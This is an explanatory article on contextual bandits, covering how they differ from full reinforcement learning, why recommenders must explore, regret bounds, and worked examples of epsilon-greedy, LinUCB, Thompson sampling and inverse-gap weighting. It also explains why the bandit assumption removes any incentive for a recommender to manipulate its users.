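# Contextual bandits: how they learn what to show, and whether they can plan to manipulate users

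## What is a contextual bandit, and how does it differ from full reinforcement learning?

A contextual bandit is a machine learning problem in which a program repeatedly observes a situation, picks one action from a list and receives feedback on how well that action did. The standard example is a news site that has some information about a reader, puts one article in the top slot and records whether she clicks. The site gets no information about whether she would have clicked on a different article. Advertisers, online shops, streaming services and clinical researchers all face problems of this kind. Li (2023), in the MIT lecture *Between the Theory & Practice of Contextual Bandits in Recommender Systems*, called contextual bandits "the most widely deployed form of RL" and listed Amazon, Facebook, Google, Netflix and Spotify among the everyday users.

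Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in a high total reward. In full reinforcement learning, an action can both bring in reward now and change the situation the program faces next. In a contextual bandit, an action still brings in reward but is assumed not to affect the next situation. This difference matters because a recommender that collects more reward once its users have changed might learn to change them. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that the algorithms built for contextual bandits "are not optimized to be manipulative". Whether that conclusion holds depends on exactly what the contextual bandit model assumes.

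### One round

The program that does the choosing is the learner, and everything it deals with is the environment. They interact in rounds, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to some total T. A round has three steps:

1. The environment produces a context xₜ, which the learner observes.
2. The learner picks one action aₜ out of K options.
3. The environment returns a reward rₜ for that action.

The context is what the learner observes before it acts, such as the reader's past clicks and device, and the time of day. The action is the one option it picks, here the article it shows. The reward is a single number, for instance 1 for a click and 0 for no click, though Li's lecture also lists watch time, revenue and healthcare measurements. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) splits the environment into a generator of contexts and a generator of rewards, both fixed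 and unknown to the learner. The quantity to learn is then the expected reward r(x, a), the average reward for action a in context x.

*The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Langford and Zhang, 2007) defines the problem as a series of rounds. Each round begins by drawing a context together with a reward for every action. The learner sees the context, chooses an action, and finds out the reward for that action but never the rewards for the others. This is called bandit feedback. If the site shows a sports reader an article on the budget and she ignores it, the site has learned something about the budget article but nothing direct about the match report it could have shown her.

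In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, a program that learns to label photographs gets the correct label for each training picture, so it can work out how every possible answer would have scored. A bandit learner has only the data that its own choices produced, so it must sometimes try actions that look inferior to find out how well they work.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy maps each context to one action, so sports readers might always get article A and politics readers article B. A randomized policy maps each context to probabilities over the actions, written π(a | x), so sports readers might get A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Randomizing helps with exploration, and *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) notes that it also lets the learner later use records of its actions to evaluate or improve other policies.

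A fixed policy chooses an action based only on the current context. The learning algorithm, as Langford and Zhang define it, also uses the whole record of earlier contexts, actions and rewards, so it can switch to a better policy over time.

### Two readers and two articles

Suppose a site has two articles and two equally common groups of readers. Sports readers click on article A with probability 0.10 and on B with probability 0.04. Politics readers click on A with probability 0.03 and on B with probability 0.08. The context is the reader's group. With two contexts and two actions, there are four deterministic policies, and the value of each is the average of two click probabilities, one for each group.

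| Sports readers see | Politics readers see | Expected clicks per visit |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.09 |
| A | A | 0.065 |
| B | B | 0.06 |
| B | A | 0.035 |

The best policy averages ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.08 = 0.09 clicks per visit. A site that ignores the reader's group does best by showing everyone article A, which averages 0.065. Over a thousand visits, using the context yields about 90 clicks instead of 65. A randomized policy that shows each group its preferred article nine times in ten, and the weaker article otherwise, averages 0.0845.

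All of this arithmetic uses the four click probabilities, which the learner doesn't know at the start. It has to estimate them from clicks while it is serving readers. Its regret is the reward it loses along the way compared with the best policy.

The site that ignores the groups is solving a multi-armed bandit, the older problem with actions and rewards but no context. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several arms with unknown payouts and has to decide which to pull. With only two groups, such as sports readers and politics readers, a site can solve a contextual bandit by running a separate ordinary bandit for each. This stops working when there are many contexts, because the amount of data needed grows in proportion to their number, as Langford explained in a blog post titled *Contextual Bandits*. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a reader make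 1,048,576 contexts, most of which will turn up rarely or never. Treating every possible policy as an arm of one large bandit doesn't help either, because the data needed then grows with the number of policies. A usable method has to apply what it learned from one reader to similar readers, which is why contextual bandit methods draw heavily on supervised learning.

### What the full model adds

The standard model of full reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a state in place of a context. The state summarizes everything about the past that is relevant to what will happen next. In each round, the learner observes the state s, picks an action a, and receives a reward. The next state s′ is then drawn from a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a). Because this distribution depends on a, the learner's action helps determine the state it faces in the next round,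 unlike in a contextual bandit, where actions don't affect future contexts.

Because actions have later consequences, an MDP needs a statement of how much the future counts. There are two common ways to give one. The horizon is the number of rounds of reward that the objective adds up, starting with the present one, so a learner with a horizon of 5 counts the current reward and the next four. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down each further round, and the learner then maximizes the expected value of

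rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a click ten rounds from now counts about 0.35 times as much as a click now. With γ = 0, only the current reward counts, which is the same as having a horizon of 1.

An MDP becomes a contextual bandit under one restriction, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes as

P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ).

The equation means that, given the current context, the action does not affect the next context. If seeing article B makes a sports reader more likely to come back as a politics reader, the equation is false and the site faces an MDP. If her group stays the same whatever the site shows her, the equation can hold. According to the survey, this restriction separates exploration, which is finding out which action is best in the current context, from planning, which is choosing actions for the sake of the states they lead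 to. Full reinforcement learning mixes the two. A bandit learner still has to explore, but it has nothing to plan for. Once it knows the expected rewards, choosing the best action for the current round is also the best it can do over the long run.

Definitions differ somewhat in how strict they make this restriction. The equation above lets contexts change on their own, as when evening readers follow afternoon readers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses a stricter version in which each context is independent of both the previous context and the action. Langford and Zhang likewise assume a fresh draw from the same distribution in every round.

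*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) instead allows contexts to arrive in any order, even if an adversary chooses them in response to the learner's past actions. The restriction is in the scoring, which compares the learner with the best action for each context that arrived and gives it no credit for causing better contexts to arrive. This allows for actions that affect users, but the measure of success ignores any such effect.

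| Setting | Observed before acting | Observed afterwards | What the action affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Features of the example | The correct answer | The score on this example |
| Multi-armed bandit | Nothing | Reward of the chosen action | This round's reward |
| Contextual bandit | The context | Reward of the chosen action | This round's reward |
| MDP | The state | Reward of the chosen action, and the next state | This round's reward and the next state |

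The word "horizon" can be confusing because bandit researchers also use it for the total number of rounds, T. In one paper, Langford and Zhang write of a "time horizon T" that may be very long, and also remark that their setting is essentially the same as reinforcement learning with a hard horizon of 1. Both statements are correct. A news site may run its bandit for a hundred million visits and try to maximize total clicks, but each visit is a separate problem, and only what the bandit has learned carries over to the next. From here on, "horizon" means the number of rounds of reward that the objective counts when valuing an action.

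### Where the problem and its name came from

Thompson posed the first bandit problem, a version without contexts, in 1933. He had clinical trials in mind, where a doctor wants to find out which of two treatments is better without giving too many patients the worse one. Robbins gave the problem its modern form in 1952.

Patients differ, however, and a treatment that suits one may harm another. Michael Woodroofe took such differences into account in a 1979 paper, again about clinical trials. *From Ads to Interventions*, a survey of bandit methods for mobile health, identifies it as the first paper on contextual bandits. Woodroofe studied the myopic rule, which gives each patient whatever treatment currently looks best for that patient and never chooses one to gain information. His main result was that this rule is asymptotically optimal, meaning roughly that its disadvantage vanishes in the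 limit. Sarkar (1991), in *One-Armed Bandit Problems with Covariates*, obtained the same result in a more general model, where the goal was to maximize the total discounted reward from an endless sequence of patients. These results rest on particular statistical assumptions, and they do not show that a news site can do without exploration.

In 2005 Chih-Chun Wang, Sanjeev Kulkarni and Vincent Poor studied "bandit problems with side observations". They assumed that the learner knows the general form of the reward distributions but not their parameters. Langford and Zhang, then at Yahoo! Research and Rutgers University, wanted to match advertisements to web pages, where nobody could supply that knowledge. They still assumed independent draws from a fixed distribution, but they assumed nothing about the form of the rewards and asked the learner to do nearly as well as the best policy in a chosen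 set. Their paper also gave the setting the name "contextual bandit". It had previously been called "bandits with side information" and "associative reinforcement learning".

Practitioners still disagree on whether contextual bandits count as reinforcement learning. Li's lecture presents them as the simplest setting in the field, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) treats them as the special case with horizon one. Gilbert and colleagues report that practitioners often count them as reinforcement learning because they have actions, rewards and a policy. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) instead uses a rule of thumb that assigns problems with evolving states to reinforcement learning and problems without them to online learning, the study of programs that learn from data as it arrives. It acknowledges that there is no clear-cut boundary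 between the two.

Both sides of this dispute agree on the mathematics, and either usage is defensible, but the inconsistency makes public statements about recommenders harder to interpret. A company that says it does not use reinforcement learning may well be running a contextual bandit, and its engineers may not use that term either. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, such systems are so common that in most applications they are not even called contextual bandits.

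## Why must the learner explore, and what does exploring cost?

A site that learns only from the articles it shows can stay wrong forever about the ones it doesn't show. The sports readers in the earlier example click on article A 10% of the time and on article B 4% of the time, but the site doesn't know these rates. Suppose it shows each article once, then always shows the one with the higher average click rate so far. Woodroofe studied this myopic rule in clinical trials, and computer scientists call a learner that follows it greedy.

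Now suppose the first reader sees A and doesn't click, and the second sees B and does. A's average is 0 and B's is 1. B's average will soon fall toward 0.04, but that one click keeps it above 0, so the site never shows A again and A's average stays at 0. The probability of this start is 0.9 × 0.04, or 3.6%. When it happens, the site loses an average of 0.06 clicks per visit, or about 600 clicks over 10,000 visits by sports readers.

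The site can also get stuck in a more common way. About 86% of the time, neither article gets a click on its first showing. If the site breaks ties at random, it keeps showing both until one gets a click, and from then on it shows only that one. B gets that first click with probability 0.04 / (0.10 + 0.04), or about 29%. Overall, the greedy site settles on the wrong article about 28% of the time.

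Because of bandit feedback, the site learns nothing that could correct A's average while it shows B. To correct that average, it has to show A, the article that looks worse. This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, where exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on the evidence so far.

Starting with more data helps less than one might expect. If the site first shows each article 100 times, the chance that A gets no clicks and B gets at least one is about 3 in 100,000, but A can also fall behind when it gets some clicks. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general proofs that greedy learning fails. For two arms, it showed that the probability of failure scales with the difference in expected reward and doesn't shrink exponentially as the initial sample grows. The paper models online shoppers who each read all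 the reviews, buy whichever product looks better and leave a review. No shopper has a reason to test the product that looks worse, so the crowd behaves like a greedy algorithm. A small share of optimists, who judge each product by the top of the plausible range for its quality, greatly reduces the losses.

### Measuring the loss

For a bandit without contexts, Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines regret over T rounds as

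R(T) = T · μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ(a) is the expected reward of action a and μ* is the highest of these. For the sports readers, regret is 0.06 times the number of times the site shows B. The definition uses click probabilities instead of actual clicks, so a lucky run doesn't count in the learner's favor.

The growth of regret with T matters most. A site stuck on B has a regret of 0.06T, which is linear because the site loses as much on the millionth visit as on the tenth. The greedy site gets stuck permanently in only a fixed share of its runs, but that is enough to make its average regret linear too. The average doesn't show how much the regret varies between runs. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives a similar example, in which greedy choice has no regret after the initial pulls with probability 0.81 but misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01.

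If regret grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than T, the average loss per visit shrinks toward zero. Robbins showed in 1952 that this is possible with two arms. *Herbert Robbins* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, describes his rule. The player chooses the arm that looks better so far, except at a sparse set of times fixed in advance, when the player must try the arm with fewer samples. These forced trials never stop, so mistaken estimates eventually get corrected, but the trials become rare enough that the regret they add per round shrinks toward zero. Robbins did not establish how small the regret could be.

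### Testing first and choosing afterwards

The most familiar way to explore is to run a test and then act on the result, which bandit researchers call explore-then-commit. For example, a company shows two versions of its website to equal numbers of visitors, then uses the winner from then on. The hard part is deciding how long to test. The table applies explore-then-commit to 10,000 visits by sports readers.

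| Showings of each article before committing | Clicks lost during the test | Chance of committing to B | Expected clicks lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | about 23% | about 140 |
| 200 | 12 | just under 1% | about 17 |
| 2,000 | 120 | almost zero | about 120 |

Showing each article 200 times works well as a test here, but only someone who already knew the click rates could have picked that number. If the rates had been 10% and 9%, the same test would have selected the wrong article more than a third of the time.

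Slivkins derives a test length that doesn't depend on the gap. Testing K actions N times each adds at most K × N regret. The averages are then accurate to within roughly √(log T / N), so each later round adds at most about that much regret. Choosing N to balance these two sources of regret makes both N and the total regret grow roughly as T^(2/3). That is sublinear, but Slivkins shows that learners can do better by adjusting how much they explore as results come in. A fixed test keeps giving half the readers the weaker article long after the evidence is clear, and once the test ends, the site ignores any evidence that it chose the wrong one.

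Letting the company stop the test early removes only part of this waste. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, studied two options with normally distributed rewards and an unknown gap Δ between their means. They let the length of the test depend on the results so far. The best such strategy still had regret of about 4 log(T)/Δ for large T, compared with 2 log(T)/Δ for strategies that never have to commit. A learner that hasn't committed can go back to the other option if the apparent winner starts to do worse than expected.

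### How little exploring is enough?

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a lower limit on exploration. It applies to any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T, whatever the true rewards are. This condition excludes a site that always shows A, which has no regret with sports readers only because it happens to be right. For every other learner, the number of times it must try an inferior action grows at least as fast as log T divided by a number called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For clicks, that number is

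I(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the click rate of the inferior article and q that of the best one. It measures how much evidence each showing of B provides, on average, that B's rate is not as high as A's. With p = 0.04 and q = 0.10,

I = 0.04 ln(0.4) + 0.96 ln(0.96/0.90) ≈ 0.0253.

The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so over 10,000 visits the site must show B about 9.21 / 0.0253 ≈ 364 times. It loses an average of 0.06 clicks each time, or about 22 clicks in total.

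The limit grows logarithmically because each extra showing of B cuts the site's remaining doubt by the same proportion. The site needs to rule out the possibility that B is really a 10% article that has had bad luck. The chance of such an article getting clicks on only 4% of m showings falls roughly as e^(−0.0253m), reaching about 1 in 10,000 after 364 showings. A longer run needs a little more certainty, because a mistake would lose more clicks. Over a million visits, the limit rises to only about 546 showings and 33 lost clicks, compared with 60,000 lost clicks for a site that always showed B.

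The theorem behind these figures describes what happens as T grows without limit, so they may be inaccurate for 10,000 visits. The 200-showing test in the table lost only about 17 clicks, less than the theorem's minimum of 22. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because if the test stayed at 200 showings while T grew, its small chance of choosing the wrong article would make its regret grow linearly. Garivier and colleagues note that experiments often find regret below the Lai–Robbins figure. For click rates of 10% and 9%, the formula gives about 16,000 showings of the worse article, which is impossible in 10,000 visits.

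The worst case arises when click rates are close, as in that case. Telling apart two click rates that differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² showings of each article. With K articles and T visits, the site therefore can't reliably detect gaps smaller than about √(K/T). If the gap is about that size, the site will choose wrongly on a sizeable share of visits and lose about √(K/T) each time, for a total on the order of √(KT). Slivkins proves that every algorithm has expected regret of at least a constant times √(KT) on some problems. Algorithms that drop an action once the evidence is clearly against it come within a factor of √(log T) of this limit. For two articles and 10,000 visits, √(KT) is about 141, but this is not a forecast of lost clicks because the bound also depends on the constant.

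The logarithmic rate applies when the click rates stay fixed as the number of visits grows, while the square-root rate applies to the click rates that are hardest for the learner at a given number of visits.

### What contexts add

In a contextual bandit, regret measures how far the learner falls short of the best policy instead of the best single action. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) uses the most demanding comparison, an oracle that knows every reward parameter and picks the best action for each context. Other researchers fix a set of policies, called a policy class, and compare the learner with the best one in it.

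Regret depends on the class of policies the learner is compared with. If the class contains only "show everyone A" and "show everyone B", the best policy in the two-reader example gets 0.065 clicks per visit. A learner that matches it has no regret, but gets 0.025 fewer clicks per visit than a site that shows each group its preferred article. A richer class contains better policies, but the learner needs more data to find the best one.

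Running a separate bandit for each of X contexts gives a worst-case regret on the order of √(XKT). With 1,048,576 contexts and two articles, this guarantee is useless until the site has had more than two million visits. Learning over a class of N policies can give far lower regret, on the order of √(KT ln N). With a million policies, that is only about 3.7 times √(KT), because showing article A once gives evidence about every policy that would have shown A to that reader. The learner therefore never has to test the policies one by one.

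A formula linking features to rewards can reduce regret further. Suppose d numbers describe each reader, and the expected reward of each article is a weighted sum of them. Bastani and colleagues cite earlier work that achieved regret on the order of d√T for contexts arriving in any order. If contexts are independent draws from one distribution, and readers for whom two articles are almost equally good are not too common, regret can grow as slowly as log T.

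### Looking ahead about knowledge

Exploring gives up reward now for reward later, so it resembles the planning that a contextual bandit is supposed to lack. But under the bandit assumption, showing A today affects later reward only through the data it gives the site, not by changing the reader.

A small example with coins makes this precise. You have two flips and want as many heads as possible. One coin lands heads 55% of the time. The other is new, and you consider every possible bias equally likely, so its chance of heads on the first flip is 50%. Flipping the known coin twice gives 1.10 expected heads. Now try the new coin first. If it lands heads, your estimate of its bias rises to 2/3 and you flip it again. If it lands tails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and you switch to the known coin. The expected total is

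0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 1.108.

The new coin is worth flipping even though it looks worse, because the result helps the learner make a better second choice. The flip changes only what the learner knows, not the coin itself.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) formulates this kind of bandit problem as an MDP whose state is the learner's belief about the coins. Two numbers, a and b, describe the belief about each coin, and both start at 1 if every bias is equally likely. The estimated chance of heads is a/(a + b). Heads adds 1 to a, and tails adds 1 to b. The state is the list of these pairs for all the coins, and flipping a coin changes only that coin's pair.

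In a contextual bandit, the full state is the belief bₜ together with the context xₜ. If actions and rewards don't affect later contexts, the probability of the next state splits into two factors:

P(bₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₁ | bₜ, xₜ, aₜ) = P(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ, xₜ, aₜ) × P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ).

The action appears in the first factor, which describes the learner's knowledge, but not in the second, which describes users. A learner that plans perfectly in this model will sometimes show an article to find out whether people like it, but never to make them like it, because the model includes no such effect. Manipulative planning means choosing an action because it will change the user in a way that raises later reward, so it would require the action to appear in the second factor too.

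A bandit's horizon of 1 therefore applies only to effects on the user. If a learner maximized only the present click, information would have no value and the learner would be greedy.

Computing the best exploration plan exactly is usually infeasible because there are too many possible beliefs to consider. For n arms and h rounds, their number grows as h^(2n), according to *Reinforcement Learning*, so ten articles and a thousand visits give about 10^60. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* traces the exact approach to Bellman, who in 1956 applied dynamic programming, which works backward from the last round. Scully and Terenin retell a story in which a well-known researcher, told that someone had solved the multi-armed bandit, replied that the problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

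John Gittins solved an important case of this problem, in which future rewards are discounted and the arms are independent. He showed that the learner can rate each arm separately and always play the one with the highest rating. If the learner could stop playing an arm at any time and take a fixed lump sum instead, it would take a large sum at once but keep playing if the sum were small. The arm's rating, now known as the Gittins index, is the sum at which stopping at once and playing on are equally good.

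With a discount factor of 0.9, a coin known to land heads 55% of the time has an index of 0.55 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.5. A new coin with an expected bias of 50% would be worth 5 if you had to keep flipping it forever. Its index is higher than 5 because it includes the value of learning about the coin, which lets you keep flipping if the coin turns out well and take the money if it doesn't.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) reports that a version for a fixed number of rounds approximates the best plan well but not exactly. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the method doesn't extend to contextual bandits, for which exact planning is provably intractable. Practical algorithms such as LinUCB and Thompson sampling therefore use simpler rules to decide when an uncertain action is worth trying.

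### Exploring on people

For a news site, exploring means a few hundred readers see a duller article, but in other settings it can do real harm. Lai and Robbins called clinical trials a "more worthy setting" for the problem than slot machines, and in a trial each exploratory choice gives a patient the treatment that currently looks worse. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) extends the concern to lending and to predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. It says that exploring in these cases sacrifices one person's well-being for the possible benefit of others, which raises a question of fairness.

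There are also commercial reasons to avoid exploring. Bastani and colleagues note that a badly chosen advertisement can lose a customer permanently. The advertisement then also affects who visits later, which the bandit model assumes can't happen. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) add that exploration takes extra engineering work and that a platform can't force its users to try unfamiliar products.

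Not exploring can also harm people. A doctor who always gives the treatment with the best record so far treats each patient as well as current knowledge allows, but may give every later patient the worse treatment. Those later patients would have benefited from what the doctor could have learned by trying the other treatment on earlier ones. This harm is harder to see because nobody chose it for any particular patient.

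Sometimes the conflict disappears because people vary enough. Bastani and colleagues proved that with two actions and rewards that are weighted sums of the context features, a greedy learner can achieve the best possible rate of regret under a condition they call covariate diversity. Roughly, whatever the learner believes, each action must look best for some group of people, and that group must vary in every feature. A site that underrates an article will then still show it to readers whose other interests make it look promising, and their clicks will correct the estimate.

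The site with two kinds of reader doesn't meet this condition. Once the learner estimates that sports readers prefer B, it stops showing them A, and politics readers' clicks provide no information about sports readers. The condition also fails if any feature is the same for everyone, as in a model that gives each article a baseline popularity. If an article's baseline estimate is very low, the learner may rate it poorly for every possible reader.

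Kannan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by letting an adversary choose the contexts and then adding small random changes to them. With these changes, greedy choice achieved sublinear regret, though in some cases it needed some initial training data. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthened this result by showing that, under such diversity, the greedy learner almost matches the best regret rate of any algorithm on the same problem. Both results again assume linear rewards. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) confirms that most of the notable positive results for greedy choice are for linear contextual bandits.

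Greedy choice has also done well on real data. Bastani and colleagues report that in the 2018 bake-off of contextual bandit algorithms, it had lower regret than a wide range of other algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets. Slivkins and colleagues describe the large-scale evidence as mixed, citing a later version of that study.

Their theorem explains why results differ so much by identifying exactly when greedy choice fails, for problems with a finite list of possible reward functions. Without contexts, it fails when there is a "decoy", another possible set of rewards in which an inferior action has the same reward as before but is now the best choice. Suppose sports readers click on A 10% of the time and on B 4% of the time, but the site can't rule out that A's rate is only 1%. If it shows only B, it can never tell these two possibilities apart. If it knew that the two rates added up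 to 14%, B's clicks would reveal A's rate and greedy choice would succeed. With contexts, greedy choice works for linear rewards and sufficiently diverse contexts, but it almost always fails if the learner knows only that similar contexts have similar rewards.

A site usually can't know in advance whether its contexts are diverse enough for a greedy algorithm to work well. Bastani and colleagues therefore proposed Greedy-First, which starts out greedy and regularly tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If they aren't, it switches to a standard algorithm that explores. Greedy-First has the same long-run guarantee as algorithms that explore from the start, and when the contexts are diverse enough, it will probably never have to explore.

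## How do the main algorithms choose what to show?

The best-known practical rules for exploring are ε-greedy, LinUCB, Thompson sampling and inverse-gap weighting. Each of them estimates every action's reward from past data, and they differ in how they turn the estimates into a choice. One round is enough to see the difference. A sports reader arrives at a site with three articles, and the site has this record of earlier sports readers:

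| Article | Showings | Clicks | Click rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| B | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| C | 20 | 1 | 5% |

A is almost certainly better than B. C is new, so its record is weak evidence of its true click rate. An article with a true click rate of 10% would get at most one click in 20 showings about 39% of the time. A greedy site shows A and may never find out how good C is.

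### ε-greedy

An ε-greedy site fixes a small number ε, say 0.1. On each visit it shows the best-looking article with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it picks one of the K articles at random, and this random pick can land on the best-looking article too. The probabilities are therefore

p(a) = 1 − ε + ε/K for the article with the highest estimate, and ε/K for each of the others.

With ε = 0.1, the sports reader sees A with probability 93.3%, and B and C with probability 3.3% each. The method works with any model that can predict rewards, and a programmer can add it to an existing recommender in a few lines of code.

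The weakness of ε-greedy is that it ignores how much is already known about each option. B gets as many exploratory showings as C, although showing B again would add almost no information. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) criticize ε-greedy in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* for failing to "write off" actions that have almost no chance of being best, and add that the waste grows with the number of actions.

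With a constant ε, the algorithm also keeps losing clicks to random picks for as long as it runs. If C's true rate is 5%, these picks lose about 0.0037 clicks per visit, or about 3,700 over a million visits. If ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the loss per visit falls toward zero. Langford and Zhang's epoch-greedy algorithm works much like ε-greedy with a shrinking ε.

### LinUCB

LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each article's estimated reward and shows the article with the highest total. "UCB" stands for "upper confidence bound", the top of the plausible range for an article's reward. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced the algorithm for Yahoo's front page.

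It assumes that an article's expected reward is a weighted sum of the reader's features. The reader is a list of d numbers, x, and each article has its own unknown list of d weights, θ. For every article the site keeps a d × d matrix M, which starts as the identity matrix, and a list b, which starts as zeros. Each round then goes as follows:

1. For each article, compute the estimated weights θ̂ = M⁻¹b.
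2. Give the article the score θ̂ᵀx + α√(xᵀM⁻¹x).
3. Show the article with the highest score and observe the reward r.
4. For that article only, add xxᵀ to M and add r·x to b.

The estimate in the first step comes from ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the weights toward zero while data are scarce. The square root in the second step measures how uncertain the estimate is for this article and readers like x, and α sets how much that uncertainty counts.

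Suppose the only features are the two reader groups, with sports readers coded as (1, 0) and politics readers as (0, 1). For a sports reader, the estimate then simplifies to the number of clicks divided by n + 1, and the bonus to α/√(n + 1), where n is the number of sports readers who have seen the article. With α = 1:

| Article | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.132 |
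| B | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| C | 0.048 | 0.218 | 0.266 |

LinUCB shows C with probability 1. If C's click rate stays near 5%, its score will drop below A's after about 130 more showings, and the site will return to A. The site won't show B in the meantime. With α below about 0.28, the site would have shown A straight away. Li and colleagues derive α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2) for an interval that holds with probability 1 − δ, or about 2.4 for 95% confidence. They warn that this value may be larger than necessary, and they chose α by testing values on a day of data.

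The matrix becomes useful when readers have mixed interests. If 99 sports readers and 3 politics readers have seen an article, its bonus with α = 1 is 0.1 for a sports reader and 0.5 for a politics reader. For a reader with features (0.6, 0.8), who leans toward politics, the bonus is √(0.36/100 + 0.64/4), or about 0.40. LinUCB thus explores an article with the kinds of reader for whom it has little data.

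### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, the site keeps a probability distribution over each article's click rate. It explores by drawing a random rate from each distribution and showing the article with the highest draw. Thompson proposed this method in a 1933 paper. Russo and colleagues report that academics largely ignored it until two influential papers showed that it performed well in practice.

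For clicks, the site can use the pair of counts from the coin example, with clicks in place of heads. The pair defines what statisticians call a beta distribution. Starting from (1, 1), A is now at (101, 901), B at (41, 961) and C at (2, 20). On one visit the draws might be 0.097 for A, 0.043 for B and 0.121 for C, so the site would show C. If C's draw on the next visit were 0.06 and the other two stayed about the same, the site would show A.

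Over many draws, A ranks first about 64% of the time, C about 36% and B almost never. These figures are also the probabilities that each article is the best, given the data and the starting beliefs. The algorithm therefore explores articles that might be best and automatically stops exploring them when the data rule them out.

The starting beliefs matter while there is little data. Starting at (1, 1) assumes too high a rate for a news article and raises C's expected rate to 2/22, or 9%. A site that knew most articles get around 5% could start each one at (1, 19). It would then show C on only about 9% of visits.

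With many features, the site draws weights instead of click rates. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, draw them from a normal distribution centered on the ridge estimate,

θ̃ ~ N(θ̂, v²M⁻¹),

and play the action whose features give the highest reward under θ̃. The matrix is built in the same way as LinUCB's, so the standard deviation of the drawn score is v√(xᵀM⁻¹x). LinUCB adds a fixed number of standard deviations to every estimate, while Thompson sampling adds a random number that can be negative. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026), which applies bandits to sending each question to one of several AI models, goes from one method to the other by swapping the fixed bonus for this draw.

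### Inverse-gap weighting

LinUCB and Thompson sampling need a measure of uncertainty, which is easy to compute for a linear model but hard for a large neural network. Inverse-gap weighting needs only the model's predictions. Abe and Long devised it in 1999 for linear models, and Foster and Rakhlin (2020) showed in *Beyond UCB* that it turns almost any regression method into a contextual bandit algorithm. They called the algorithm SquareCB.

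In each round, the regression model predicts a reward for every action. The site finds the action with the highest prediction and gives each other action the probability

p(a) = 1 / (K + λ · gap(a)),

where gap(a) is the difference between the highest prediction and the prediction for a. The favorite gets the remaining probability. The site draws an action, observes the reward and passes the result to the regression model as one more training example. (Foster and Rakhlin write γ for λ, which has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

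If the model's predictions match the click rates seen so far and λ = 100, B gets a probability of 1/(3 + 6), or 11.1%, and C gets 1/(3 + 5), or 12.5%, which leaves 76.4% for A. With λ = 1,000, B and C each get less than 2%, because a larger λ means less exploring. In theory, λ should be higher for long runs and for models that learn quickly. For a linear model with six weights and 200,000 visits, it should be roughly 100.

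The formula limits what exploration can cost. An action's probability multiplied by its gap is always less than 1/λ, so if the predictions are right, showing B loses at most 0.01 clicks per visit on average however bad B is. If the predictions are wrong, the site still shows the underrated article often enough to collect data that correct them. Foster and Rakhlin put the two cases into one inequality. In each round,

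expected regret ≤ 2K/λ + (λ/4) × expected squared prediction error.

A site can therefore do badly for long only if its regression model keeps making large errors, and a good regression method doesn't.

The three articles, under all the rules:

| Method | A | B | C | What drives exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | Nothing |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | Chance alone |
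| LinUCB, α = 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | Uncertainty about the estimate |
| Thompson sampling, start (1, 1) | 64% | almost 0% | 36% | Probability of being best |
| Inverse-gap weighting, λ = 100 | 76.4% | 11.1% | 12.5% | Closeness to the best prediction |

Inverse-gap weighting treats B and C almost alike because it uses only their predicted rates, 4% and 5%, and doesn't measure uncertainty by accounting for how many times each was shown. The settings of ε, α and λ are illustrative, and changing them could change which methods explore more.

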